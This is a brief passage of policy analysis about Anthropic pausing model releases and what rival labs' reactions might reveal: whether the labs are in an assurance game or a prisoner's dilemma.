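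Amodei's November essay also had a purpose, since he presented the pauses as first steps toward the legislation he wanted. Anthropic's actions are therefore better evidence than either document, and the company did slow down alone, at least for a few weeks.

Rivals' responses to Anthropic's pause may show which game the labs are in. If the rivals want to wait but need assurance that others will too, we should expect at least one of them to hold back a model during the pause. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will release as usual and try to win Anthropic's customers.
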